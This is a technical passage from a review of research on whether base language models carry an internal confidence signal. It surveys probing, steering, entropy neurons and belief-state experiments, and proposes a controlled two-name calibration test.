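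Another baseline is the model's own token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines whether the confidence that models state in words only reflects these probabilities. The same doubt applies to a probe at the end of a question, because the model computes the probabilities of the first answer token from the same activations. If the answers are single words, the probe may predict semantic confidence just by recovering those probabilities. The probe has to outperform them, preferably on full-sentence answers, to show that the model has predicted an answer class before choosing its wording.

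### What probes found in base models

Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, trained linear probes on six base models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using 16 question sets that ranged from trivia to programming. Each probe used one layer's activations to predict whether the model's most likely next token would be correct.

For the six base models, the best layer predicted correctly on 72% to 78% of TriviaQA questions and 59% to 75% of Natural Questions. On GSM8K, accuracy ranged from 44% for the smallest Llama model to 88% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Larger models were not consistently better. The most informative layers were usually in the middle of the network or somewhat later.

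The researchers compared these results with the 50% expected from guessing, which is a fair baseline only when half the model's answers are right. For the smallest Llama model, the probe correctly predicted whether the model's answer was right on 86% of PopQA questions. If the model answered only 15% of those questions correctly, always predicting "wrong" would be 85% accurate. Using AUROC would have avoided this problem.

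The probes also found no single confidence direction. The directions for different question sets were nearly at right angles, and a probe trained on one set usually predicted correctness on the others at close to chance. Some related sets were exceptions. In Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, probes trained on one set of mathematical word problems also worked on two others. This looks more like a collection of cues specific to certain kinds of questions than a general signal of confidence. The poor predictions on other sets are better evidence for this than the angles. The angles are weak evidence by themselves because a probe with thousands of weights partly fits noise, and the noise in two question sets points in unrelated directions.

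Cohen and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes the signal easier to read. When we average their best accuracies over the 16 sets, tuning raises the average from 0.69 to 0.73 for Llama 3.1 8B but leaves it at 0.72 for Qwen3. Tuning also raised Llama's calibration error on multiple-choice questions, so a model's signal of correctness can become easier to read without its confidence becoming better calibrated.

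### Reading correctness after the answer

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models questions from TruthfulQA, each with a right or wrong answer, and looked for a confidence signal by training probes on the activations at the last token of the answer. Like P(True), this measures whether a model can judge an answer it has been given, not whether it can predict its confidence before answering.

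Three of their 11 models were base models, all old GPT-2 models with fewer than a billion parameters. Their probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.84, compared with 0.91 to 0.97 for the eight instruction-tuned models. The signal occupied two to eight dimensions. Checking whether a new answer's activations were closer to the average for right answers or the average for wrong ones classified it about as well as the probes did.

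To check that the signal didn't depend on style, the researchers wrote each answer in five ways and gave them all to the instruction-tuned Qwen2 model with 7 billion parameters. In the dimensions that carried the signal, the variance between right and wrong answers was 17.4 times the variance between versions of one answer. That ratio is high partly because the researchers chose those dimensions for separating right from wrong answers. The AUROC of 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions is stronger evidence.

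The reworded versions only added a phrase such as "The answer is:" or "Simply put," before the answer. The answer itself never changed, including its last token, where the researchers recorded the activations. The control therefore shows that the signal persists when the introduction changes, but not that it tracks meaning. Truth probes on other models had become less accurate when researchers altered the statements more heavily.

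The signal was also much weaker for answers the model had produced itself. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen2's AUROC was 0.957 for supplied answers but 0.688 for its own. Much of the higher score may come from differences between good and bad answers that are less useful when a model judges its own choice.

Probes transferred to other subjects less well in the base models than in the rest. For GPT-2, probes trained only on TruthfulQA were at chance on three other question sets (0.50 to 0.51). Training on several sets at once raised scores for five instruction-tuned models to between 0.73 and 0.91, but the GPT-2 models reached only 0.50 to 0.56. Cho and colleagues point out that their instruction-tuned models were also larger, so either size or tuning could explain the difference. In Qwen2, limiting the probe to five dimensions instead of 3,584 improved transfer by 0.10 to 0.14. This suggests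 that noise explains part of the transfer failure, which Cohen and colleagues also found.

### What a successful change would look like

A probe can identify a direction to change, but we need to decide in advance what the change should do. In an invented example, a base model gives Canberra a total probability of 0.70 over three wordings, and Sydney the remaining 0.30. On a set of practice questions, researchers have found that pushing the activations one unit along a direction lowers the log-odds of the most likely answer by 0.5. (The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds.) For the new question, they can therefore predict

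new odds = (0.70 / 0.30) × e^−0.5 = 1.415

This is a probability of 0.586. If the direction acts on the answer and not on particular words, all the wordings of Canberra should fall by the same proportion:

| Answer | Before | Change to the whole class | Change to one first word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.400 | 0.335 | 0.172 |
| It's Canberra | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.276 |
| The capital is Canberra | 0.100 | 0.084 | 0.138 |
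| Sydney | 0.200 | 0.276 | 0.276 |
| It's Sydney | 0.100 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| **All wordings of Canberra** | **0.700** | **0.586** | **0.586** |

The last column shows what would happen if the push only made "Canberra" less likely as a first word. The total for Canberra is the same, although two of its three wordings became more likely. Researchers can't distinguish the two cases from semantic confidence alone, so they have to measure the probability of each wording.

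They should also test the size of the effect. A push of two units should reduce the probability of Canberra to 0.46. Sydney would then be the more likely answer, so they must keep tracking Canberra. They also need many questions, because with 50 samples before the push and 50 after it, the expected fall of 0.114 on a single question is only slightly more than its standard error of about 0.095.

Changing the signal should not affect unrelated answers, but which answers are unrelated depends on the signal. If the direction is specific to Australia, changing it should not affect the answer to a question about France. Changing a general confidence direction should affect the model's confidence about both countries, but it should not change the relative probabilities of Sydney and Melbourne or make the model worse at continuing ordinary text.

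Random directions of the same length should not have the same effects as the confidence direction. The comparison should ideally include directions that the model normally uses for something else, because a random direction may have little effect just because the network ignores it.

Researchers can also remove the signal by replacing each question's position along the direction with the average position over all questions. If the model's confidence depended on this signal, removing it might leave the same confidence on every question. The model could then still be calibrated, but it would have no resolution, meaning its confidence would not distinguish questions it answers correctly from those it gets wrong. Researchers should therefore report the Brier score or AUROC as well as the calibration error.

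Passing these tests would show that the model uses a confidence signal that acts on meanings. The signal could still get its information from word frequencies, so researchers would also have to run the tests on questions with equal word frequencies.

### Pushing a model towards correct answers

Cho and colleagues changed the activations of six instruction-tuned models along the correctness direction as the models answered 617 TruthfulQA questions. For Qwen2 with 7 billion parameters, the error rate was 56% with unchanged activations, 61% with the strongest change towards "incorrect" and 52% with the strongest change towards "correct". The last two rates differ by 9.1 percentage points, whereas changes along a random direction and along one at right angles to the correctness direction altered the error rate by less than a point.

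The controls were less reassuring for some other models. In Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, the correctness direction reduced the error rate by 2.8 points, while a random direction increased it by 3.1 points and a direction at right angles to the correctness direction increased it by 4.5. The researchers report the 7.3-point gap between the correctness direction and the right-angled one as the specific effect, but 4.5 points of that gap came from the control increasing errors. With only one random direction and one right-angled direction, we can't tell how often an arbitrary direction would reduce the error rate by 2.8 points.

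The experiment also measured accuracy rather than calibration. The researchers always took the most likely next token and scored the answer by its overlap with lists of right and wrong answers, so a push that changed only the models' confidence could have left every answer the same. Their pushes changed how often the models chose the right answer, which is not evidence about calibration.

The researchers also removed the correctness direction from the activations, and the probe's AUROC fell to about 0.50 in all five models tested, including two base models. This shows that the probe depended on the direction, but not that the models did, because the researchers measured the probe's predictions and not the models' answers. A third method, which swapped parts of the activations between right and wrong answers, has the same limitation because the researchers ran it on stored activations and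 aimed to reverse the classifier's prediction.

Cho and colleagues mention a more relevant 2025 study, in which Joshi and co-authors found that calibration changes from layer to layer and that a low-dimensional direction in the activations is involved. If researchers found such a direction in a base model, it would be a natural candidate for the test of wordings.

### Features for known and unknown names

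A model might set its confidence partly by recognising the name in a question. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) searches for a signal of this recognition with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations into a few active features from a long list. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space. The autoencoders were trained on the base versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

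They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and they left out the cases in between. They then scored each feature at the last token of the name:

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

The score for detecting unknown names reverses the subtraction. The researchers ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types of name and kept the top-ranked ones, so a feature that worked only for films wouldn't be selected. One of the resulting features responded to LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another to the invented player Wilson Brown and "20 Angry Men". As expected, the features for unknown names were also more active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

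To see what the features do, the researchers moved to the chat versions of the models, which can decline to answer. They added a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations:

new activations = old activations + α × feature direction

Adding the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline almost all of 100 questions about each type of name, and could make it decline even a question about a well-known player. Adding the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals and, in one case, led the model to make up details about Wilson Brown. The researchers compared these effects with the average effect of ten random features added at the same strength. They also altered the weights so that no part of the network could write along the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. This second test matters because the added vectors were about twice the usual length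 of the activations and could have disturbed the network in other ways.

Attention patterns suggest how the signal works. When Gemma 2 recalls a fact, its early layers gather the parts of a name at the name's last token. Later attention heads then move facts from there to the position where the answer begins. These heads attend less to unknown names. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to known names, and adding the known-name feature increased it. If little information about a particular person reaches the end of the question, a base model may have to rely on what is common for people in general, which would usually make its answer less certain. The researchers did not measure this last step.

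These features were present before post-training, so they are some of the better evidence for a confidence signal in base models. But the refusals came from chat models, and a refusal is not a measure of semantic confidence. Recognising a name also isn't enough to determine confidence in a particular answer. A model that recognises Michael Jordan may be able to give his birthplace but not his mother's name. If his name comes before the rest of the question, the feature's activation there is the same for both questions. A false association with a well-known person can also produce activations much like those for correct recall.

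The features may also measure familiarity. Known names are probably more common in training text, and the separation score doesn't control for this. Adding one letter to a known name, as in "Michael Joordan", is enough to activate the unknown-name feature. This could be sensible, since there may be no such player, or the feature could depend on spelling. Comparing names that appear equally often in training text, and adding natural variants such as nicknames, would help decide between these explanations.

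Ferrando and colleagues found a different kind of feature in chat models, at a token after the question. In one small Gemma chat model, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it responded to phrases about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation". This looks more like a concept of not knowing than a name-familiarity feature does. But they searched for it only in chat models, so we don't know from this work whether base models have it.

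### Neurons that regulate confidence in the next token

The most detailed evidence from base models concerns individual neurons in the last layer. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies two types in models such as GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2. Entropy neurons make the model's prediction for the next token more or less spread out. Token-frequency neurons move the prediction towards or away from each token's frequency in the training text.

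Entropy neurons affect a model's next-token scores indirectly. Before the model calculates these scores, it rescales its final activations to a standard size. A few directions in the activations (about a dozen of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 Small) hardly affect the scores. An entropy neuron writes almost entirely into these directions. This makes the activations larger while adding almost nothing to the scores directly, so the rescaling shrinks the parts that determine the scores.

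In a simplified example, the part of the activations that affects the scores has length 3, and the part that doesn't has length 0. An entropy neuron raises the length of the second part to 4, so the total length becomes √(3² + 4²), or 5. After rescaling to a total length of 1, the first part has length 0.6 instead of 1, so all score differences shrink to 60%. If Canberra's score was 2 points above Sydney's, the gap is now 1.2, and the probability of Canberra falls from 0.88 to 0.77, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same.

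To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation, first letting the rescaling respond and then holding it constant. Holding the rescaling constant made no significant difference for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, but it removed much of the effect on the loss for six entropy neurons. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing the effects of three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy of the predictions by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%.

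The neurons seem to act as a hedge against confident mistakes. One neuron in GPT-2 Small slightly increased the loss when the model's prediction was right, but prevented a much larger loss when the model was confidently wrong. When the researchers repeated a passage of 100 tokens, the model could predict the second copy with high confidence. Limiting this neuron's activation reduced the entropy of those predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence.

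Token-frequency neurons can act directly on the scores. Stolfo and colleagues took the logarithm of each token's frequency in Pythia's public training text and subtracted the average logarithm. This gave them a direction in the space of scores along which common tokens rise and rare ones fall. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, they found neurons that had less effect on the loss when the scores were held constant along this direction. The model's predictions were also closer to the overall token frequencies when it was less certain.

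The two mechanisms have different effects. Suppose "Sydney" is ten times as common as "Canberra" in the training text, and a model gives 0.70 to the right city in two questions. An entropy neuron shrinks the score gap to 60%, while a small push along the frequency direction multiplies the odds in Sydney's favour by 10^0.2, or 1.58:

| Question | Right answer | Before | After entropy change | After frequency push |
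|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Canberra | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Largest city in Australia | Sydney | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.79 |

Flattening reduces confidence in both answers, while the frequency push reduces it only in the rarer word, so a researcher could use pairs like this to tell which mechanism caused a change. Bringing predictions closer to the word frequencies can also mean making common tokens less likely. One Pythia neuron did this, apparently because the model was otherwise predicting them even more often than their frequency justified. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) argues that these neurons are just one visible part of a more general direction, through which other neurons and attention heads can also make a model rely more or less on word frequency.

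These experiments meet part of the standard because they changed confidence in base models in an explainable way, and changing random neurons did not have the same effect. But they concern the next token rather than the answer class. Flattening the distribution over the first token makes "Canberra" less likely, but it also raises the chance of an unusual opening such as "The", which may still lead to Canberra, so the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer would not move together. The frequency push depends on token counts, so it is closer to a surface correlation than to a concept.

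Entropy neurons also don't seem to explain why post-training changes confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that base models and their post-trained versions had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties. It may have missed some because it searched among neurons with large weights, and *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that the entropy neurons in Llama 3 8B have smaller weights than its other neurons.

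Concepts could still matter earlier in the network by influencing when an entropy neuron becomes active. Stolfo and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Small, attention heads that detect repeated text increase the activity of the strongest entropy neuron. Blocking three of these heads brought the neuron's activity almost back to its level before the repetition. They did not trace what activates entropy neurons on factual questions. The same neuron could lower a model's confidence in the answer "Canberra" because the model has a rich internal state for Australia and its cities, or because the question contains a rare word.

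## Training models on text with controlled statistics

In natural text, word counts and concept relationships vary together. English text mentions Paris more often than Canberra, and it also connects Paris to more people and events and describes it in more ways. A model with a rich internal state for each city would be more confident about Paris, and so would a model that used only the frequency of the name. Comparing questions with equal counts removes some of this overlap, but the questions may still differ in statistics that researchers didn't think to count.

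Researchers who generate the training text themselves can vary the relationships between concepts while keeping the counts fixed. They then have to train a new model on each version, so the models are usually small.

### Concept structure when no context repeats

In theories based on co-occurrence, two contexts get similar internal states because the same words follow both. But a long context almost never occurs twice, so the training text usually contains only one next word for it. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) asked in *Structure Before Collapse* whether concept structure still appears when every context is unique.

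Neural collapse is a reason to expect that it won't. Image classifiers that train for long enough reach this state, in which all the images with one label have nearly the same activations and the groups for different labels are equally far apart. The activations for cars are then as far from those for trucks as from those for dogs. The theory of neural collapse predicts that a language model trained on unique contexts will end up with activations that depend only on the next word.

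The simplest of the three artificial languages has two colours and four shapes, which make eight labels with 100 examples each. Each example consists of an ID number, a shade and a kind of shape. For instance, "768 dark-red small-circle" has the label "red circle". Each ID appears only once, so no context repeats. The researchers compared the model's activations with two predictions. Under the semantic prediction, the similarity of two examples depends on how many attributes they share, so a red circle is closer to a red square than to a blue square. Under the other prediction, similarity depends only on whether they have the same label.

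After 30 passes through the data, the activations matched the semantic prediction, with a correlation close to 1 in some models. By 10,000 passes they had moved towards the label-only arrangement. The larger models moved further towards each arrangement. In the second language, the object of a sentence depends on the classes of its subject and verb. In the third, nested brackets determine which earlier word sets the category of the last one. The activations followed the same course in both languages, although the semantic grouping in the third was still faintly visible at the end.

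A much simpler model shows where the early structure comes from. It ignores word order, adds up one vector for each token and rescales the total to a standard length. Suppose that it has a single vector for "red", which 400 examples share, 100 for each of the four red labels. The first training step therefore moves this vector equally towards all four. The vector for "circle" moves equally towards "red circle" and "blue circle". Under the starting conditions that Zhao and colleagues assume, a red circle moves in these proportions:

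| Label | Movement from "red" | Movement from "circle" | Movement from the ID | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 100 | 100 | 1 | 201 |
| Each other red label | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Each other blue label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These proportions reflect the number of shared attributes. But every example also has its own ID vector, so with enough training the model can move each example to where its loss is lowest, and at that point only the label matters.

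The experiment therefore doesn't remove co-occurrence completely. Each whole context is unique, but "dark-red" still appears with four different labels, and a model that ignores word order can use those counts. Zhao and colleagues show that concept structure can form even when every context is unique, as most contexts in real training text are. They also note that language models usually don't go through the same text thousands of times, so the later collapse may not apply to these models.

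Each context in these languages also has exactly one correct label, so the loss is lowest when the model gives that label a probability of 1. Testing whether a network can learn the right degree of uncertainty requires text in which the preceding text only partly determines what comes next.

### Uncertainty about something no token names

A hypothetical diary records only whether its writer took an umbrella or a hat each day. On rainy days she takes the umbrella with probability 0.8, and on dry days with probability 0.2. The weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.9. The diary never mentions rain, but anyone predicting the next entry should estimate the probability of rain.

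Before the first entry, rain has a probability of 0.50. If the first entry is "umbrella", the probability that it rained that day becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

The weather may change overnight, so the probability of rain on the next day is 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1, or 0.74. The probability of another umbrella is then 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2, or 0.64. Repeating these steps gives:

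| Diary so far | Probability of rain next day | Probability of "umbrella" next |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Umbrella | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Umbrella, umbrella | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Umbrella, umbrella, hat | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Umbrella, hat | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The last two diaries end with the same two words but lead to different predictions, so counting short sequences isn't enough. The best predictor tracks a probability for each state of the weather, even though no token stands for the weather.

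A process like this, in which hidden states produce visible tokens, is called a hidden Markov model, and the probabilities of its states make up a belief state. Researchers looking for belief states in a network have to choose which day's state the belief should describe. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) uses the belief about the coming state (0.74 after one umbrella) rather than the updated belief about the past one (0.80), because the belief about the coming state is based on exactly what the model has read when it makes its prediction.

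In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from such processes. For one process with three hidden states and three tokens, the possible belief states form an intricate repeating pattern inside a triangle. A linear probe recovered this pattern from the network's activations, and it also worked on sequences not used to fit it. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the pattern disappeared.

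In the diary, the probability of "umbrella" is always 0.2 plus 0.6 times the probability of rain, so a linear probe can't show whether a network represents the weather or only the next word. The three-state process has the same problem. A second process avoids it by producing two random bits, followed by a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but the network needs to keep the first bit to predict the third. Shai and colleagues found that the distances between activations closely matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect). The match with next-token probabilities was much weaker (0.31), so the network had learned distinctions that it didn't need for the next token.

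The loss covers only one token at a time, but the model makes a new prediction at each position in the text. Information that is useless for predicting the next token can therefore reduce the loss two tokens later.

### Whether the networks use these beliefs

Shai and colleagues read the belief states but did not alter them. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) used an ordinary linear probe to push the three-state network's activations towards chosen beliefs. The probe had read the beliefs almost perfectly, but pushing the activations had virtually no effect on the network's predictions.

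The fault was in the probe. An ordinary linear probe gives each direction in the activations a weight of

weight = covariance with the belief / variance of the activations along that direction

If a direction hardly varies, dividing by its variance can produce a huge weight even when the covariance is tiny. One direction with almost no variance accounted for about 92% of the probe's squared weight. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, produced a probe that read beliefs less accurately, but pushes along it changed the network's predictions largely as intended. The average squared error after a push fell from 0.214 to 0.002. The network does use its belief states, but the most accurate probe had missed the directions the network uses. The same mistake could affect a probe for confidence in a larger model.

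*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports similar success with sequences from two interacting agents. After the researchers replaced the network's belief about one agent, its predictions were almost as accurate for the new belief as they had been for the original one.

In a later paper, *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), each token combined the outputs of five independent processes, and nothing in the tokens showed that there were five. Tracking every combination of the processes' hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take 10. The trained network used about 10. A network can therefore learn to separate the unlabelled causes behind its text. A language model might separate a person's birthplace from their job in the same way.

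Larger models trained on ordinary text can form similar representations from a prompt. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six openly available models on sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 for each combination of model and process. Altering the represented beliefs in the last third of the layers moved the models' predictions towards those implied by the new beliefs. The study used processes chosen because the models could predict them almost optimally. But a predictor that used only the last three to five letters was typically about as accurate as Qwen3.5-9B, so accuracy alone doesn't show that the model tracks the hidden state. The experiments also don't rule out that the alterations worked only through the part of the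 belief that determines the next letter.

These experiments are good evidence that next-token training can produce a graded estimate of something the text never names. When that estimate is accurate, the resulting predictions are calibrated. For example, after one umbrella, an accurate estimate gives a 64% chance that the next entry is "umbrella", and it is 64% of the time. But the experiments don't show that a belief formed from one set of tokens carries over to another, which would have to happen if confidence depended on a concept.

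*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) comes closer to that test. Its text consists of groups of three tokens, a two-valued cause and two effects, in random order. Each effect agrees with its cause 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on which of three sets the tokens come from. With 80% agreement, the cause that matches a single effect has a probability of 0.80. A second effect raises this to 0.94 if it agrees with the first and lowers it to 0.50 if it disagrees.

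For one set of tokens, the researchers never trained the models to predict the cause after both effects, so the models had to learn from the other sets how to combine two clues. On these new combinations, their error was about ten times their overall error but still far below a random baseline's. Altering the models' internal belief also changed their predictions roughly as probability theory requires. The models had only 4,051 parameters, and the text names the cause here, since the cause has its own tokens. Still, the models applied a rule for handling uncertainty to tokens they had never been trained to use it on.

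### Surprise without expressed doubt

A model can have an accurate internal estimate without expressing it in words. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a 318-million-parameter model from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, the literary language of pre-modern China. The text is natural, but the researchers had the whole training corpus and could search it for any phrase.

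The model's average perplexity was 31.3 on 92 real historical events, 74.7 on 92 invented ones and 132.8 on 92 real events with a fictional detail, such as a poet who passes the imperial examination and then presents the art of flying. Six of the eight models tested, including English and Japanese ones, also had lower perplexity on real history than on invented history. The exceptions were the two smallest Japanese models.

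The model expressed doubt, with phrases such as "I do not know", in 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar questions and 8.3% of its answers to familiar ones. Chen and colleagues treat this difference as only suggestive because it comes from seven stages of a single training run. In Classical Chinese texts, officials often say "this foolish minister does not know" out of politeness before giving a detailed answer, and the model apparently learned this custom. None of the eight models expressed significantly more doubt when a question was unfamiliar.

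This fits the argument from the loss that a model should produce "I do not know" as often as writers do in similar passages. It also means that counting such phrases is a poor way to measure a base model's uncertainty.

The perplexities are weaker evidence for concepts than they seem, because a model that only counted short phrases could also assign higher perplexity to the invented events. The researchers searched the corpus and found that complete real prompts appeared at most once, so the model had not simply memorised them. However, one phrase from a real prompt, about a general setting out from Longxi, appeared 40 times, while "campaign against the Arab Empire", from an invented event, never appeared. The study also measured the perplexity of the prompt, not agreement among sampled answers, so it can't show whether the model's semantic confidence was calibrated.

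### A proposed test with two names

The following design is a proposal, not a published experiment. It would test whether a model's uncertainty about a person depends on the person or on the name used in the question.

Researchers invent 2,000 people and give each of them two names that share no tokens, such as Tarn Velloway and Osk Brimmond. One sentence connects the names: "Osk Brimmond is another name for Tarn Velloway." Ten sentences, each in a separate document, state a birthplace using only the first name. For half the people, nine of these sentences name one of 20 invented towns and the tenth names a different one. For the other half, the split is six to four. The researchers then ask the trained model where Osk Brimmond was born.

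Every first name appears 11 times and every second name once, so name frequency can't separate the two halves. Second names never appear near any town. Each town should be the more common answer equally often in both halves, so that the general rate for every town is 1 in 20.

The text also needs training examples, perhaps 10,000 people whose birthplaces appear under both of their names. Without them, the text would not show that facts given under one name also apply to the other, and a model could reach the lowest possible loss without using the connection. Mohammadpour and Franke's models likewise learned to combine clues by training on tokens that showed the full pattern.

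To score calibration, the researchers draw one more statement about each person, using the same odds, and treat it as the right answer. If they instead treated the more common town as the right answer, a model that always favoured that town would be right about everyone, so confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 would be too low.

If Keld is the town that most sentences give for Tarn Velloway, the confidence in Keld under the name Osk Brimmond could follow several patterns:

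| Confidence, 9-to-1 people | Confidence, 6-to-4 people | Interpretation | Calibrated overall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | The uncertainty travels with the person | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | The uncertainty stays with the string | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | The answer travels, but its degree of certainty does not | Yes |
| 0.48 | 0.33 | The model gives the connection only half its weight | No, underconfident |

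Three of these patterns are calibrated, so a calibration score can't distinguish them. The researchers need to compare the confidences in the two halves and should look at individual people as well as averages. An average of 0.48 could also come from a model that gives 0.90 for half the people and 0.05 for the rest, which would mean it learned some connections fully and others not at all.

### Comparing a transformer with simpler models

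The researchers should train a transformer, an n-gram model and a co-occurrence model on the same text. The n-gram model will probably fail because "Osk Brimmond was born in" never appears in that text. It has to use the shorter sequence "was born in", which gives every town a probability of 0.05.

The co-occurrence model might succeed. Osk Brimmond appears near Tarn Velloway, and Tarn Velloway appears near Keld nine times and near another town once. A program that followed these two links in the table of counts would give Keld a probability of exactly 0.90, and would give 0.60 for someone in the other half. Word vectors might preserve the same indirect connection, just as seasonal words kept the months in order after researchers deleted the direct evidence. The researchers would have to use the practice people to set the scale that converts the vectors' scores into probabilities.

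If the co-occurrence model succeeded, indirect word statistics would be enough to transfer uncertainty from one name to another. The transformer's success on the same questions would then not be evidence that it had learned anything beyond those statistics.

Researchers could distinguish the two models by adding another group of people. For them, the connecting sentence would be "Osk Brimmond once met Tarn Velloway", and the practice people would include similar pairs with unrelated birthplaces. The right confidence would then be 0.05, because meeting someone is not evidence of a shared birthplace. A simple co-occurrence model would probably still favour Keld, since the two names appear together just as often as before. A transformer that gave 0.90 after "is another name for" and 0.05 after "once met" would be using the stated relationship between the two names. Researchers could then alter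 its activations to test whether both names lead to the same internal state.

### How the test could mislead

A transformer might fail because it can't recall that the two names belong to the same person. Next-token training on "Osk Brimmond is another name for Tarn Velloway" teaches the model to produce "Tarn Velloway" after "Osk Brimmond", but not necessarily the reverse. If the sentence had the names in the opposite order, the model might fail to recall Tarn Velloway from Osk Brimmond, even though it had learned the facts about both. The researchers should therefore use each order for half the people and ask the model directly for the other name.

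Even a model that can recall the other name might not recall both it and the birthplace in one step. Putting the sentence that connects the names in the prompt would help identify the problem. If the confidences were then 0.90 and 0.60, but both were 0.05 without the sentence, the model could apply uncertainty learned under one name to the other but had not stored or retrieved the connection. The researchers also need to ask about the first name, because if confidence is already wrong there, the test under the second name can't show much.

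The amount of training could change the result. A model that is trained many times on the same ten sentences may memorise each document separately, and the semantic structure in Zhao and colleagues' models weakened under repeated training. Testing at several points during training would show whether any transfer appears early and then fades.

Small models may also behave differently from large ones. In their 2024 experiments, Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. They point out that natural language would have far more possible states than a network has dimensions. A large model would have to compress its beliefs, and researchers don't know what it would lose. A small transformer might fail the two-name test only because of its size, so researchers should train models of several sizes and check whether transfer improves as they get larger.

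A success could also mislead, because the text is so clean. Each pair of names has one unambiguous connecting sentence, and the conflicting statements are random. In natural text, people share names, sources copy one another's mistakes, and a false claim may be more common than the true one. Success would show that text statistics can be enough to attach uncertainty to a person, but not that ordinary pretraining produces calibration this way. The researchers could gradually add shared names, varied wording and copied errors to the text. They could also mix the invented biographies into ordinary text and continue pretraining an existing base model on the mixture, which would test a larger model while still controlling the statistics for the invented people.
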